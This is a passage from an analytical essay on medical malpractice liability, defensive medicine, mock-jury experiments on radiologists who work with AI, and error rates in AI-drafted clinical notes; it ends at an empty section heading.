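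The study found no measurable harm to the patients who received less care. It looked at deaths within 90 days and within a year, unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days, and safety incidents during the stay. These measures would catch a botched operation or a heart attack in a patient whom doctors had sent home. They would probably miss a tumour that an extra scan would have revealed and that killed the patient three years later.

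The NBER summary cautions that soldiers are healthier than most patients, and that military doctors are more likely to receive a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering tests than doctors who earn a fee for each service. The salaries make the result more useful for thinking about AI review, where nobody usually pays extra for careful reading, because doctors who earned little or nothing from additional tests still ordered more of them when the patient could sue.

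### Why insured doctors still worry

Doctors have reasons to care whether patients can sue, even when someone else pays the damages. Most American doctors carry malpractice insurance, and its price seldom depends on their own record of claims. But Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, point to harms that no policy covers, such as distress and a damaged reputation. Payments made on a doctor's behalf are also generally recorded in a national database that hospitals can consult.

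Panthöfer cites estimates that 7.4% of American doctors face a lawsuit in any given year and that the average doctor spends more than four years with a claim unresolved. He concludes that doctors should care more about the chance of a lawsuit than about the size of the award. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that more than 70% of malpractice suits end without a payment to the patient, so doctors' fear of lawsuits is in large part a fear of going through one.

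The same reasoning should apply to British doctors with NHS indemnity, although complaints and disciplinary hearings may worry them more than lawsuits do. Indemnity weakens the idea that legal exposure changes behaviour but does not refute it.

### Damage caps and the popular picture

Few patients are treated by doctors who are completely immune from lawsuits, so most research uses damage caps instead. These are mainly caps on compensation for pain and suffering, which makes up about half of a typical malpractice award. California introduced a limit of $250,000 in 1975, and most states later adopted caps. A cap can also prevent lawsuits, because it leaves more cases worth too little for a lawyer to take.

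Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed over 100 pieces of evidence on caps and other changes to American liability law. They gave most weight to studies that compared, over time, states that changed their laws with states that did not. Among these studies' estimates for caps and for tort reform in general, ten showed that doctors' malpractice risk fell, three showed no clear change and none showed an increase. So caps usually reduce the threat, though not everywhere.

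The review found no clear pattern to support the popular belief that doctors stop ordering needless scans when they feel safer from lawsuits. One study found fewer X-ray orders at office visits after caps on damages and some other reforms, but studies of individual states mostly found no change.

Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2019), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*, found the opposite. They followed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, in nine states that adopted damage caps in the 2000s and 20 states that had none. The main imaging tests became more common after the caps. Heart procedures such as stents and bypass surgery did not, and probably became rarer.

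According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Moghtaderi and colleagues suggest that doctors who feel less threatened are more comfortable with uncertainty, which can make treatment either cheaper or more expensive. For instance, a cardiologist who feels less threatened might order a scan and wait instead of going straight to an invasive procedure, in which case the additional scan would be a sign of less fear.

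The results also differ because a cap on awards is a much weaker change than immunity. A doctor in a state with a cap can still face years of litigation, while a doctor treating a soldier in a military hospital cannot. If doctors mostly dread being sued at all, a cap gives them little reason to order fewer tests.

Evidence from childbirth fits the popular view of defensive medicine no better. Ariel Porat gives the example of a doctor who prefers a caesarean section because its harms are less likely to lead to a lawsuit. If doctors behave this way, caesareans should become rarer when liability falls. Across studies of caesareans, induced labour and surgical cuts during delivery, Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings of a decrease, ten of an increase and 30 of no clear effect. Two studies did find that women whose pregnancies were not high-risk had fewer caesareans after caps on damages.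 These pregnancies are a better place to look for defensive surgery, because a caesarean is often the right choice in a high-risk pregnancy.

But in other studies, caesareans rose when liability fell. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) found this after damage caps, and Frakes and Gruber found it in a later study of military patients who could not sue. A caesarean can itself lead to a lawsuit, so fear may have kept some doctors from performing unnecessary surgery while pushing others towards it. These findings don't refute Porat's argument about misaligned incentives, but nobody can tell from it alone which choice a frightened doctor will regard as safe.

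Outside diagnosis and childbirth, the evidence is more consistent. Caps on damages reduced several kinds of heart procedure and antibiotic prescriptions, mostly without a visible decline in patients' health, and Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that some of this care had been defensive. They also found signs that caps attract doctors to a state or keep them there. One study found that the number of doctors rose in high-risk specialties but not in low-risk ones, which fits the idea that doctors had been avoiding lawsuits.

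Counting findings is a crude method because, as the review acknowledges, a small study that could not have detected a moderate effect counts the same as a large one that ruled it out. Most of the studies also predate the discovery that standard methods can give biased answers when states change their laws in different years. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals are often sued. But the section on diagnostic tests gives little support to the claim that lawsuits cause needless scans, which a hospital group might have wanted to make.

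### Antibiotics and a harm nobody sues over

All this shows that liability changes some of what doctors do, but not yet that it shifts their attention from what does harm to what they can be sued over. Antibiotics are a good test because needless prescriptions cause resistance, a harm spread across many people, whereas refusing an antibiotic to someone with early pneumonia may harm an identifiable patient.

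Panthöfer used a national survey of about half a million visits to American doctors between 1993 and 2011. In that period, 14 states introduced or lost a cap on damages for pain and suffering, some more than once. He compared prescribing in these states before and after each change with prescribing elsewhere.

Doctors prescribed antibiotics at about 12.7% of visits, and caps on malpractice damages lowered that rate by 0.8 percentage points, or about 6%. Doctors prescribed more cough medicine instead, which is often a better treatment for the infections in question, and the total number of drugs they prescribed did not fall. When states lost their caps, almost always because a court had struck them down, antibiotic prescribing rose again. This rise makes it less likely that prescribing was already falling when states adopted caps.

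To see whether the missing antibiotics harmed patients, Panthöfer checked hospital records for five illnesses that timely antibiotics can prevent. Admissions for four of them, including pneumonia and blood infections, did not clearly change. Admissions for mastoiditis, an infection of the bone behind the ear, rose by about 26%, but from a very low level.

He estimated that caps prevented about 14,000 antibiotic prescriptions for each additional case of mastoiditis. At $25,000 per hospital stay, the prescriptions would be worthwhile only if each one cost society less than $1.79, including side effects and resistance. He considers that unlikely. The calculation leaves out the patient's suffering, but that suffering would have to be very great to outweigh the cost of 14,000 prescriptions.

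These figures come from the 2016 working paper. The version published in a law journal, *Do doctors prescribe antibiotics out of fear of malpractice?* (Panthöfer, 2022), reaches the same conclusion. According to its abstract, doctors were "significantly less likely" to prescribe antibiotics after the reforms (it gives no percentage), and preventable hospital stays changed little or not at all.

In the working paper, caps did not reduce prescribing for patients aged 65 and over. Panthöfer argues that older patients pose less of a legal risk because they have fewer years of earnings and suffering ahead for which a court could compensate them. If he is right, doctors had been protecting themselves most carefully with the patients who could win the highest damages, even though pneumonia is more dangerous at 80 than at 30. But doctors may also give antibiotics to older patients more readily for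 good medical reasons, which would leave fewer defensive prescriptions for a cap to remove.

The effect is also small compared with the amount of unnecessary prescribing. Panthöfer cites estimates that between a quarter and a half of American antibiotic prescriptions are unnecessary. Even if every prescription that caps prevented was unnecessary, these would make up between an eighth and a quarter of all unnecessary prescriptions. American doctors also mention pressure from patients and the wish to finish the visit quickly as reasons for prescribing. Someone reviewing an AI draft at the end of a clinic also wants to finish quickly.

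### Fearing the wrong lawsuit

Doctors who prescribe antibiotics defensively may be wrong to assume that doing so protects them from lawsuits. Researchers led by Sarah Kabbani of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed 767 malpractice lawsuits over antibiotics from 2007 to 2016. Giving an antibiotic had led to a claim more often than withholding or delaying one, according to Relias Media's *Analysis Reveals Med/Mal Risks for Antibiotics Administered in ED*, a medical trade press report. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and other side effects, and poor communication with patients contributed to many of the claims.

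The analysis undermines the common belief that prescribing antibiotics carries no legal risk, but it does not prove that a doctor with an uncertain case is legally safer withholding the drug. That would require the number of claims per decision, and the lawsuits provide only the number of claims. American doctors prescribe antibiotics at about 120 million visits a year, but nobody counts the visits at which they considered one and decided against it. A lawsuit over a drug that the patient was known to be allergic to is also little help in deciding whether to treat a doubtful cough.

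Tebano and colleagues found an even wider gap between fear and experience. About 74% of the specialists in their study worried at least sometimes about liability when prescribing or advising on antibiotics, but only three out of 779 had ever been found liable or guilty over an antibiotic prescription. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a claim can be miserable even if the doctor wins. Younger specialists and those who knew of earlier lawsuits were more likely to be afraid.

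Sage and Underhill observe that doctors usually base their beliefs about liability on rumours, anecdotes and the price of insurance rather than on evidence. Doctors' understanding of the law tends to be incomplete and to change little when the law does. The second premise therefore needs amending. Doctors who fear lawsuits guard against the errors they believe they could be sued over, which may be neither the most harmful nor the most likely to end in court. If the same is true of AI review, a few widely reported cases could influence what reviewers look for more than the pattern of claims does.

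### Injuries without claims and claims without errors

The pattern of malpractice claims is a poor guide to good care for doctors. The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, the source of Joanna Shepherd's figure that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. *A Fifteen-Year Survey for Orthopedic Malpractice Claims in the Criminal Court* reports the study's finding that 3.7% of hospital patients had adverse outcomes, and attributes more than 70% of these to causes other than medical error.

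The study used records from the 1980s, and its reviewers had to judge negligence from paper files, a judgment on which experts often disagree. But later research in Utah and Colorado, which Sage and Underhill cite, also found that patients with negligent injuries often failed to sue and that some patients without such injuries did sue.

They may have had good reason. A patient who wakes from an operation unable to move his hand can't tell whether the surgeon was careless, and a lawsuit may be the only way to find out. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* makes this point and adds that many invalid claims succeed, and that payments may depend more on the severity of the injury than on the quality of the care. Stressing the failures of malpractice suits helps the paper's case for replacing them, but it also mentions a review that found a good correlation between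 the strength of the evidence of negligence and the doctor's chance of losing at trial. Courts can therefore judge the cases they hear fairly well even though the wrong cases reach them.

The early stage, when a patient decides whether to sue, matters more for deterrence. *The Analysis of Medical Malpractice Litigation Related to Diagnosis of Headache*, a paper on Japanese lawsuits, cites research in which that decision correlated poorly with negligence. A careful doctor whose patient does badly may therefore be more likely to be sued than a careless one whose patient recovers. The careful doctor learns that bad outcomes put her at risk and that extensive records help, but she learns much less about which of her habits harm patients.

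### Does the threat improve care?

Liability could still be worth its side effects if it made doctors more careful about serious errors. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), the broadest review of that question, collected 37 studies that related the risk of liability to the quality of care and found little sign that it does. The table shows the studies' results, with some studies appearing in more than one row.

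| Measure of quality | Studies | No association | Limited or partial association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. The studies they reviewed were too different to combine into one estimate.

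Sage and Underhill, writing in the same issue of the journal, find the answer convincing but object to two features of the evidence. First, the review grouped subtle changes in state law with other measures of risk, such as the number of claims and the price of insurance, which may have hidden real effects. Second, cause and effect may be reversed, because 21 of the 37 studies used measures of legal risk that included claims or insurance costs, which rise when doctors are careless. If liability makes doctors more careful but careless doctors attract more claims, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher would see no association.

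Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid the second problem. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted damage caps between 2003 and 2005. According to law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, an earlier version of the paper compared these states with 26 that did not adopt caps and found an increase of 10% to 15% across a broad range of avoidable injuries.

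The injuries increased gradually, and deaths did not increase noticeably. That may explain why other researchers missed the effect, since many looked at deaths or at the first years after a cap. Zabinski and Black relied on hospital billing records, which leave out many injuries, and they concede that some other change in the five states could be responsible. Engstrom finds the result surprising because careless doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes even without a cap. In a similar study, Frakes and Jena found that caps had only small and statistically insignificant effects on their measures of quality, with margins of error narrow enough to make a large effect unlikely.

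If Zabinski and Black are right, liability had been preventing real injuries. They measured injuries that happen to a particular patient during a hospital stay and appear in the records, so these are much closer to litigable errors than to diffuse failures. Their result is compatible with the case against liability-driven review, which accepts that fear reduces the errors people can prove. But it also suggests that simply removing the fear would lead to more of these injuries.

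How liability is divided among defendants may matter as much as the size of the award. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants at fault, so a hospital may end up paying for a mistake that was mostly the doctor's. Many states have limited this rule to bring each defendant's payment closer to its share of the blame. In their review, Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Currie and MacLeod found fewer childbirth complications after such limits and more after damage caps. Across all the childbirth studies in the review, six results showed better care after limits on joint and several liability, three showed no clear change, and none showed worse care.

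A plausible explanation is that doctors take more care when they can shift less of the damages to others. A cap on damages reduces what a doctor pays for a mistake, whereas a limit on joint liability can increase it. Both count as tort reform, so a study that combines them could easily find no effect. Insurers pay most awards, which weakens this explanation unless doctors also care about how much blame a court or settlement assigns to them.

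### Changing what the law demands

Caps on damages lower the penalty for poor care without changing what counts as poor care. Frakes and Jena compare them to changing the fine for speeding while leaving the speed limit alone. American courts have traditionally based the standard of care on what doctors customarily do, so a doctor who practises like her colleagues already meets it, and a lower penalty gives her no reason to practise differently.

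Frakes and Jena used a change in how states judge doctors to study the effect of the legal standard of care, rather than the penalty for falling short of it. Many states once judged doctors by the practice of other doctors in the area, so a doctor in a region with poor care could defend herself by showing that other local doctors' care was equally poor. Over the decades, most states switched to a national standard, including about 16 during the period of the study. The switch suddenly raised the legal standard where care had been worse than the national average and lowered it where care had been better.

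Frakes and Jena examined hospital records from 1977 to 2005. In states that had started with poor care, the new standard reduced deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes by about 7%. Preventable complications of childbirth fell by a third or more. The change also closed about half the gap in serious injuries to mothers between these states and the country as a whole. Care did not get worse in states where it had started out good, even though the law now permitted it.

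The results for deaths and mothers' injuries lose statistical significance once the analysis allows each state its own long-term trend, but those for complications and avoidable hospital admissions remain significant. The published version of *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) concludes cautiously that care "may improve" when the law sets higher standards.

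Care in the better states did not slip towards the average, as it should have if doctors did only what the law required. Their own standards, or those of their hospitals, evidently kept it up. Liability may work best as a floor that lifts the worst care and leaves the rest alone. That requires a standard doctors can recognise and meet, and negligence law does not yet have one for reading an AI draft.

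### From ordering care to checking a draft

These studies measured tests, operations and prescriptions, which all leave a record and an invoice. None observed anyone checking someone else's work. Because ordering a scan takes a doctor far less time than reading carefully, fear of lawsuits could make her order over a quarter more tests without making her spend any longer reading.

The research also does not show how doctors divide a fixed amount of attention, which is the subject of the multitask model. Frakes and Gruber found that soldiers' doctors ordered fewer tests, but not whether they used the time to listen to the patient. The age difference in Panthöfer's study comes closest, since it suggests that the same doctors protected themselves more against some patients than others. But one patient's antibiotic took nothing away from the next patient's appointment, whereas a reviewer who spends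 her minute looking up a drug dose has no time left to notice the missing follow-up.

The size of the effects is a better guide. Changes of 5% or 6% in spending and prescribing resemble the behaviour of doctors who care about patients and also worry about lawsuits, not the imaginary reviewer who cares only about claims. On this evidence, fear of lawsuits should influence how reviewers check AI drafts but not dominate it. The influence could be larger than in ordinary medicine, though. Frakes and Jena argue that under a standard based on custom, fear changes behaviour mainly when doctors are unsure what a court will regard as customary. There is very little custom for checking AI drafts, compared with decades of it for prescribing, so reviewers have to guess what a court would expect.

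## What mock jurors and experts punish when a doctor works with AI

Lawsuits over clinical AI are still too rare for verdicts to show what conduct courts punish. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that precedents are scarce even in radiology, where doctors use AI extensively. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that most malpractice cases settle out of public view and the rest take years to litigate.

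Researchers invent a case, show it to people who could serve on a jury, and ask who should win. They change one detail at a time to see what people punish. If reviewers of AI outputs face the same incentives as doctors who order needless tests, we would expect jurors to punish a doctor more harshly for missing a danger when the doctor could have avoided blame by taking the cautious option.

### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

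The psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues published one of these experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 adults a short account of a malpractice suit against a radiologist who had missed either a lung cancer that later killed the patient or a brain bleed. Participants said whether she had met her duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, describes five versions of each case. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient or the family.

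| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often it misses things | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors knew how often its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every version of a case. When she had overruled an AI alarm, mock jurors' support for her fell by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, she fared about as well as a radiologist who had worked without AI, so its error did not excuse hers.

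Jurors judge missed abnormalities harshly even without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, lay jurors can see it too and struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI alert makes the radiologist's position worse because it proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time and that she was warned.

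Another explanation, which Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right. If so, telling them about its mistakes should make them more lenient.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Participants who heard about the AI's mistakes received one of two figures set by the experiment. One was a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of the AI's alarms were wrong. The other was a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of its all-clears were wrong.

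A single program can have both rates. Suppose it reads 1,000 brain scans, flags 100 and clears 900. Fifty of the flagged patients have no bleed, and nine of the cleared patients do have one. The program has found 50 of the 59 bleeds, which is useful, but a radiologist who overrules its alarms without looking at the scans will be right half the time.

The rates also depend on how common the condition is. If bleeds were ten times rarer, about nine in ten of the same program's alarms would be false. False omission rates can be very low for a rare disease. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines software that would clear mammograms without a radiologist. Among 85,220 cleared mammograms, the software missed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught, a rate of 0.17%. It also missed 82 cancers that the radiologists had missed, so the rate a juror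 hears depends on whether it includes those.

In the brain bleed case, when mock jurors learned that half the AI's alarms were false, support for the patient fell from 73% to 49%, close to the level without AI. In the cancer case, the same information lowered support by less than six points, a difference that chance could easily produce with roughly 136 people in each group. On this evidence, telling courts the AI's error rates would help some radiologists much more than others.

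The 1% false omission rate matters more for people who check AI drafts. A note that leaves out a repeat X-ray doesn't alert the doctor to the omission, so the closest match in the experiment is the radiologist who missed what the AI missed. Jurors treated her much like a radiologist who had made the same mistake without AI. In the brain bleed case, they were much more lenient when they knew that the AI was rarely wrong when it found nothing. A doctor could so have less legal reason to look for omissions when the software has a good record. That is partly sensible, because good software omits less, but it doesn't protect the patient whose X-ray was left out.

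### Reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's group kept the missed brain bleed but changed how the radiologist worked. In the case, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but can worsen bleeding, and orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

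In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment, in which the radiologist used no AI and missed a bleed.

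The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so Carey cannot be quite right when he suggests, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that jurors punished doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. Jurors may have credited her for the effort of a second look, or they may have taken her first opinion as proof that she had thought for herself. The preprint leaves both possibilities open. A third version, in which she reads the scan twice with the alarm already on her screen, would help distinguish them.

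Negligence law is supposed to judge conduct, not results, so a careful radiologist can miss a bleed without being negligent. If reading twice really is the more careful way to work, jurors had reason to reach different verdicts even though the error and the injury were the same, and they were not necessarily rewarding the appearance of care.

It is uncertain whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result improves accuracy. Carey reports that Bernstein and colleagues presume it does, because a radiologist who has formed her own view is less likely to anchor on the AI's. According to AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein's group has also found that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists into mistakes they would not have made alone, but comparing workflows properly requires studies in which radiologists read the same scans under each one. The jury experiment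 did not include such readings.

A record of two readings also shows little about how carefully the radiologist looked. She could glance at the scan for five seconds, enter "no bleed" and open the AI result, and her file would look much like that of a colleague who had studied every slice. Bernstein acknowledges that two readings take longer and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal protection. If double reading took a third more time per scan, a radiologist who now reads 80 scans in a shift would read only 60 unless she hurried. A radiologist who was worried about liability and pressed for time would be inclined to keep both readings but shorten them.

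### Advice that departs from standard care

Treatment advice is harder to judge than whether a scan shows a bleed, because an AI may recommend something that most doctors would not do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge such cases. In its story, a hospital's AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for Ella, who has ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms Ella either way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed Americans the same story in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

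Tacconelli and colleagues analysed answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' answers matter because German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert they appoint, while American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

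| What the doctor did | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. A doctor who rejects that advice gives an unusual dose, so her decision matches neither standard care nor the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommends an unusual dose, her decision matches one of the two whether she accepts or rejects the advice, and the choice made no clear difference to her rating. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people give credit both for following standard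 care and for following the AI.

The lay results are fairly reliable. Among Americans, any real difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice is unlikely to exceed about 0.4 points, and the earlier American experiment found the same pattern. The analysis excluded 44% of the lay participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks, but the researchers had set the exclusion rules in advance.

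The evidence from physicians is weaker. Only 248 took part, so their preference for a doctor who accepts nonstandard advice could be anywhere from zero to 0.75 points. The top of that range would match their preference for a doctor who accepts standard advice, so German physicians may favour doctors who follow the AI whether or not its advice is standard. Those in the sample also came from academic hospitals and had not necessarily served as court experts.

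These findings cast some doubt on the older worry that malpractice law would stop doctors from taking unusual AI advice, because participants did not rate accepting it as less reasonable than refusing it. But even the lowest-rated decision scored above the midpoint of the scale, and a lower reasonableness rating does not necessarily mean a doctor would lose a lawsuit.

### Who else jurors could blame

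Participants in the radiologist experiments judged only the doctor, but a real lawsuit may also name a hospital or a software company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The cases included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, but none was a malpractice suit.

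About 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In a hospital, the user is often the doctor. If jurors in hospital cases behave similarly, she could pay damages for part of what they think the software did wrong.

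Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who reached a similar view of medicine. They say people see the human operator as in control and have consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

### The legally safest way to work with AI

A doctor who knew this research and cared only about lawsuits would follow the AI's alarms and accept its advice whenever it matched standard care. She would record her own opinion before looking at the AI's, mainly so that she could prove she had formed hers first. If she still disagreed with the AI, she would write down why, although none of these experiments tested whether written reasons impress jurors.

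The pressure to follow alarms may be moderate. Suppose a radiologist, worried only about losing in court, orders a repeat scan when the chance of a bleed is at least 2%. If overruling an AI alarm raises her chance of losing from 56% to 73%, her threshold for a repeat scan falls to about 1.5%. She would order extra scans only for patients whose risk is between about 1.5% and 2%.

The alarm probably affects whether the patient sues, though that calculation assumes it doesn't. In Joanna Shepherd's survey, malpractice lawyers accepted much smaller cases when the odds of winning were good, and a stored alarm that the radiologist overruled improves those odds. The radiologist may also misjudge those odds, since doctors tend to learn about liability from anecdotes.

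Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, thinks radiologists do face this incentive. He told Penn State that they risk too much by disagreeing with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

Legal costs have already shaped how at least one company checks its work. Carey reports that Virtual Radiologic, which supplies radiologists' readings to hospitals, analysed its malpractice history and internal data to find the diagnoses most expensive to miss. It chose five, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and tears in the aorta. The company runs its AI after the radiologist has signed the report, so that the software cannot bias the first reading. If the two disagree, a second radiologist decides whether to send the case back to the first, who makes the final decision.

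This is close to liability-driven review, but patients probably benefit. All five conditions can kill or disable someone quickly, so the most expensive misses are also very harmful. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the company used legal costs to decide what to check in an AI-drafted clinic note, because the errors that lead to claims there are a poorer guide to the errors that harm patients.

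### The cases without a lawsuit

Every invented case in the medical experiments ends with an injured patient. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge this limit: their study can show how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred, but not how likely the harm was. A doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit is roughly

P(injury) × P(claim, given an injury) × P(losing, given a claim),

and the experiments estimate only the last term. For diffuse failures, the middle term is close to zero, so a mock jury could condemn every vague note it saw without giving doctors much reason to write better ones.

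False alarms are missing from the experiments for the same reason. If the stroke patient had a clot and no bleed, the AI might flag his scan by mistake, the radiologist might go along with it to be safe, and the doctor might then withhold the t-PA. The patient would be left with a disability that the drug might have prevented. He would struggle to prove that it would have worked for him, and the radiologist could point out that she had heeded a warning. Jurors might be just as angry about this case, but we can't tell from the experiments, because the alarm in them is always right.

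*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect brain bleeds. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Only two said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression. Jurors therefore punish radiologists for overruling alarms, even though radiologists know from experience that many alarms are worthless.

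For a brain bleed, checking every alarm may still be right, since another look does little harm compared with a missed bleed. False alarms matter more when following one means surgery or a biopsy. Suppose that 50 of 100 alarms are false, and a radiologist using her own judgement correctly dismisses 40 of those but also dismisses two that are real. She has spared 40 patients an unnecessary procedure but missed the disease in two others. Whether that was a good trade depends on the disease and the procedure, but only the two patients whose disease she missed have a reason to sue.

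### What doctors expect

Doctors began to predict defensive use of AI before most of these results appeared. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,006 British GPs in February 2024 about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of these GPs, 34% thought the tools would increase their risk of legal action, 20% expected no change, 2% expected a decrease and 44% did not know. These figures follow the paper's breakdown of AI users and non-users, but its text swaps the 34% and 20%.

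One GP wrote that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests" that ChatGPT had suggested. Another expected lawyers to use chatbot output against doctors, and expected this to encourage defensive medicine. Both comments come from a large survey of volunteers, most of whom had never used AI at work, so they show that some doctors anticipated the problem but give little indication of how many did.

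Psychiatrists have a similar worry. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their own assessment contradicted an AI recommendation. One described a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk before the psychiatrist has talked to him. A psychiatrist who follows a false alarm to protect herself legally might keep someone in hospital who would have been better off at home.

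*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* reports that most of its ten physicians would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to additional liability. Mock jurors, however, punished radiologists for disregarding the AI. If the physicians acted on this belief, they would be protecting themselves against the wrong lawsuit, like doctors who prescribe antibiotics to avoid being sued.

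Liability may not have been the physicians' main reason. One said they would defer to "what I've reliably been using", which sounds more like trust in a familiar method than fear of a court. The interviews also concerned drug doses, for which doctors have guidelines to fall back on, rather than alarms about a possible emergency. And what physicians say they would do is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies how much responsibility they bear.

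The physicians' usual way of working may protect them better than their legal theory. Nine of the ten said they would start with the patient's information, then check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. They described this as a way to keep using their own judgement. It is also close to the order that made mock jurors more lenient towards the radiologist.

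## What clinicians correct and miss in AI-drafted notes and messages

If fear of lawsuits determines how doctors check AI drafts, we would expect them to remove invented examinations more reliably than they add missing follow-up plans, and the omissions they leave to cause substantial harm. Testing this requires measuring how often drafts contain each kind of error, how often it remains after review, and how badly it harms patients. Few studies have measured more than one of these.

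### What the drafts get wrong

Real AI scribes have also produced notes with invented examinations, like the lung examination in the opening example. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone appointments. In one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

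Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that held up after two AI models had tried to refute it. The largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Some mistakes would have been prevented if the scribes had had access to patient records. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. Two clinicians who checked samples of the errors blind upheld 32 of 33. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have an interest in the subject, but they published all their findings and instructions.

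They also showed how much an error count depends on the standard for confirming an error. When they told a model to refute every suspected error it reasonably could, it confirmed 9.3%. Under a more lenient instruction, the same model confirmed 79.0%.

This matters most for omissions, because someone has to decide what a note should have contained. Human auditors have classified between 54% and 86% of scribes' errors as omissions, whereas Fox and colleagues classified 23.1% that way. The disagreement nearly disappears when researchers count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reported 18% in a California pilot in which physicians assessed 356 drafts from their own clinics.

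### What clinicians change

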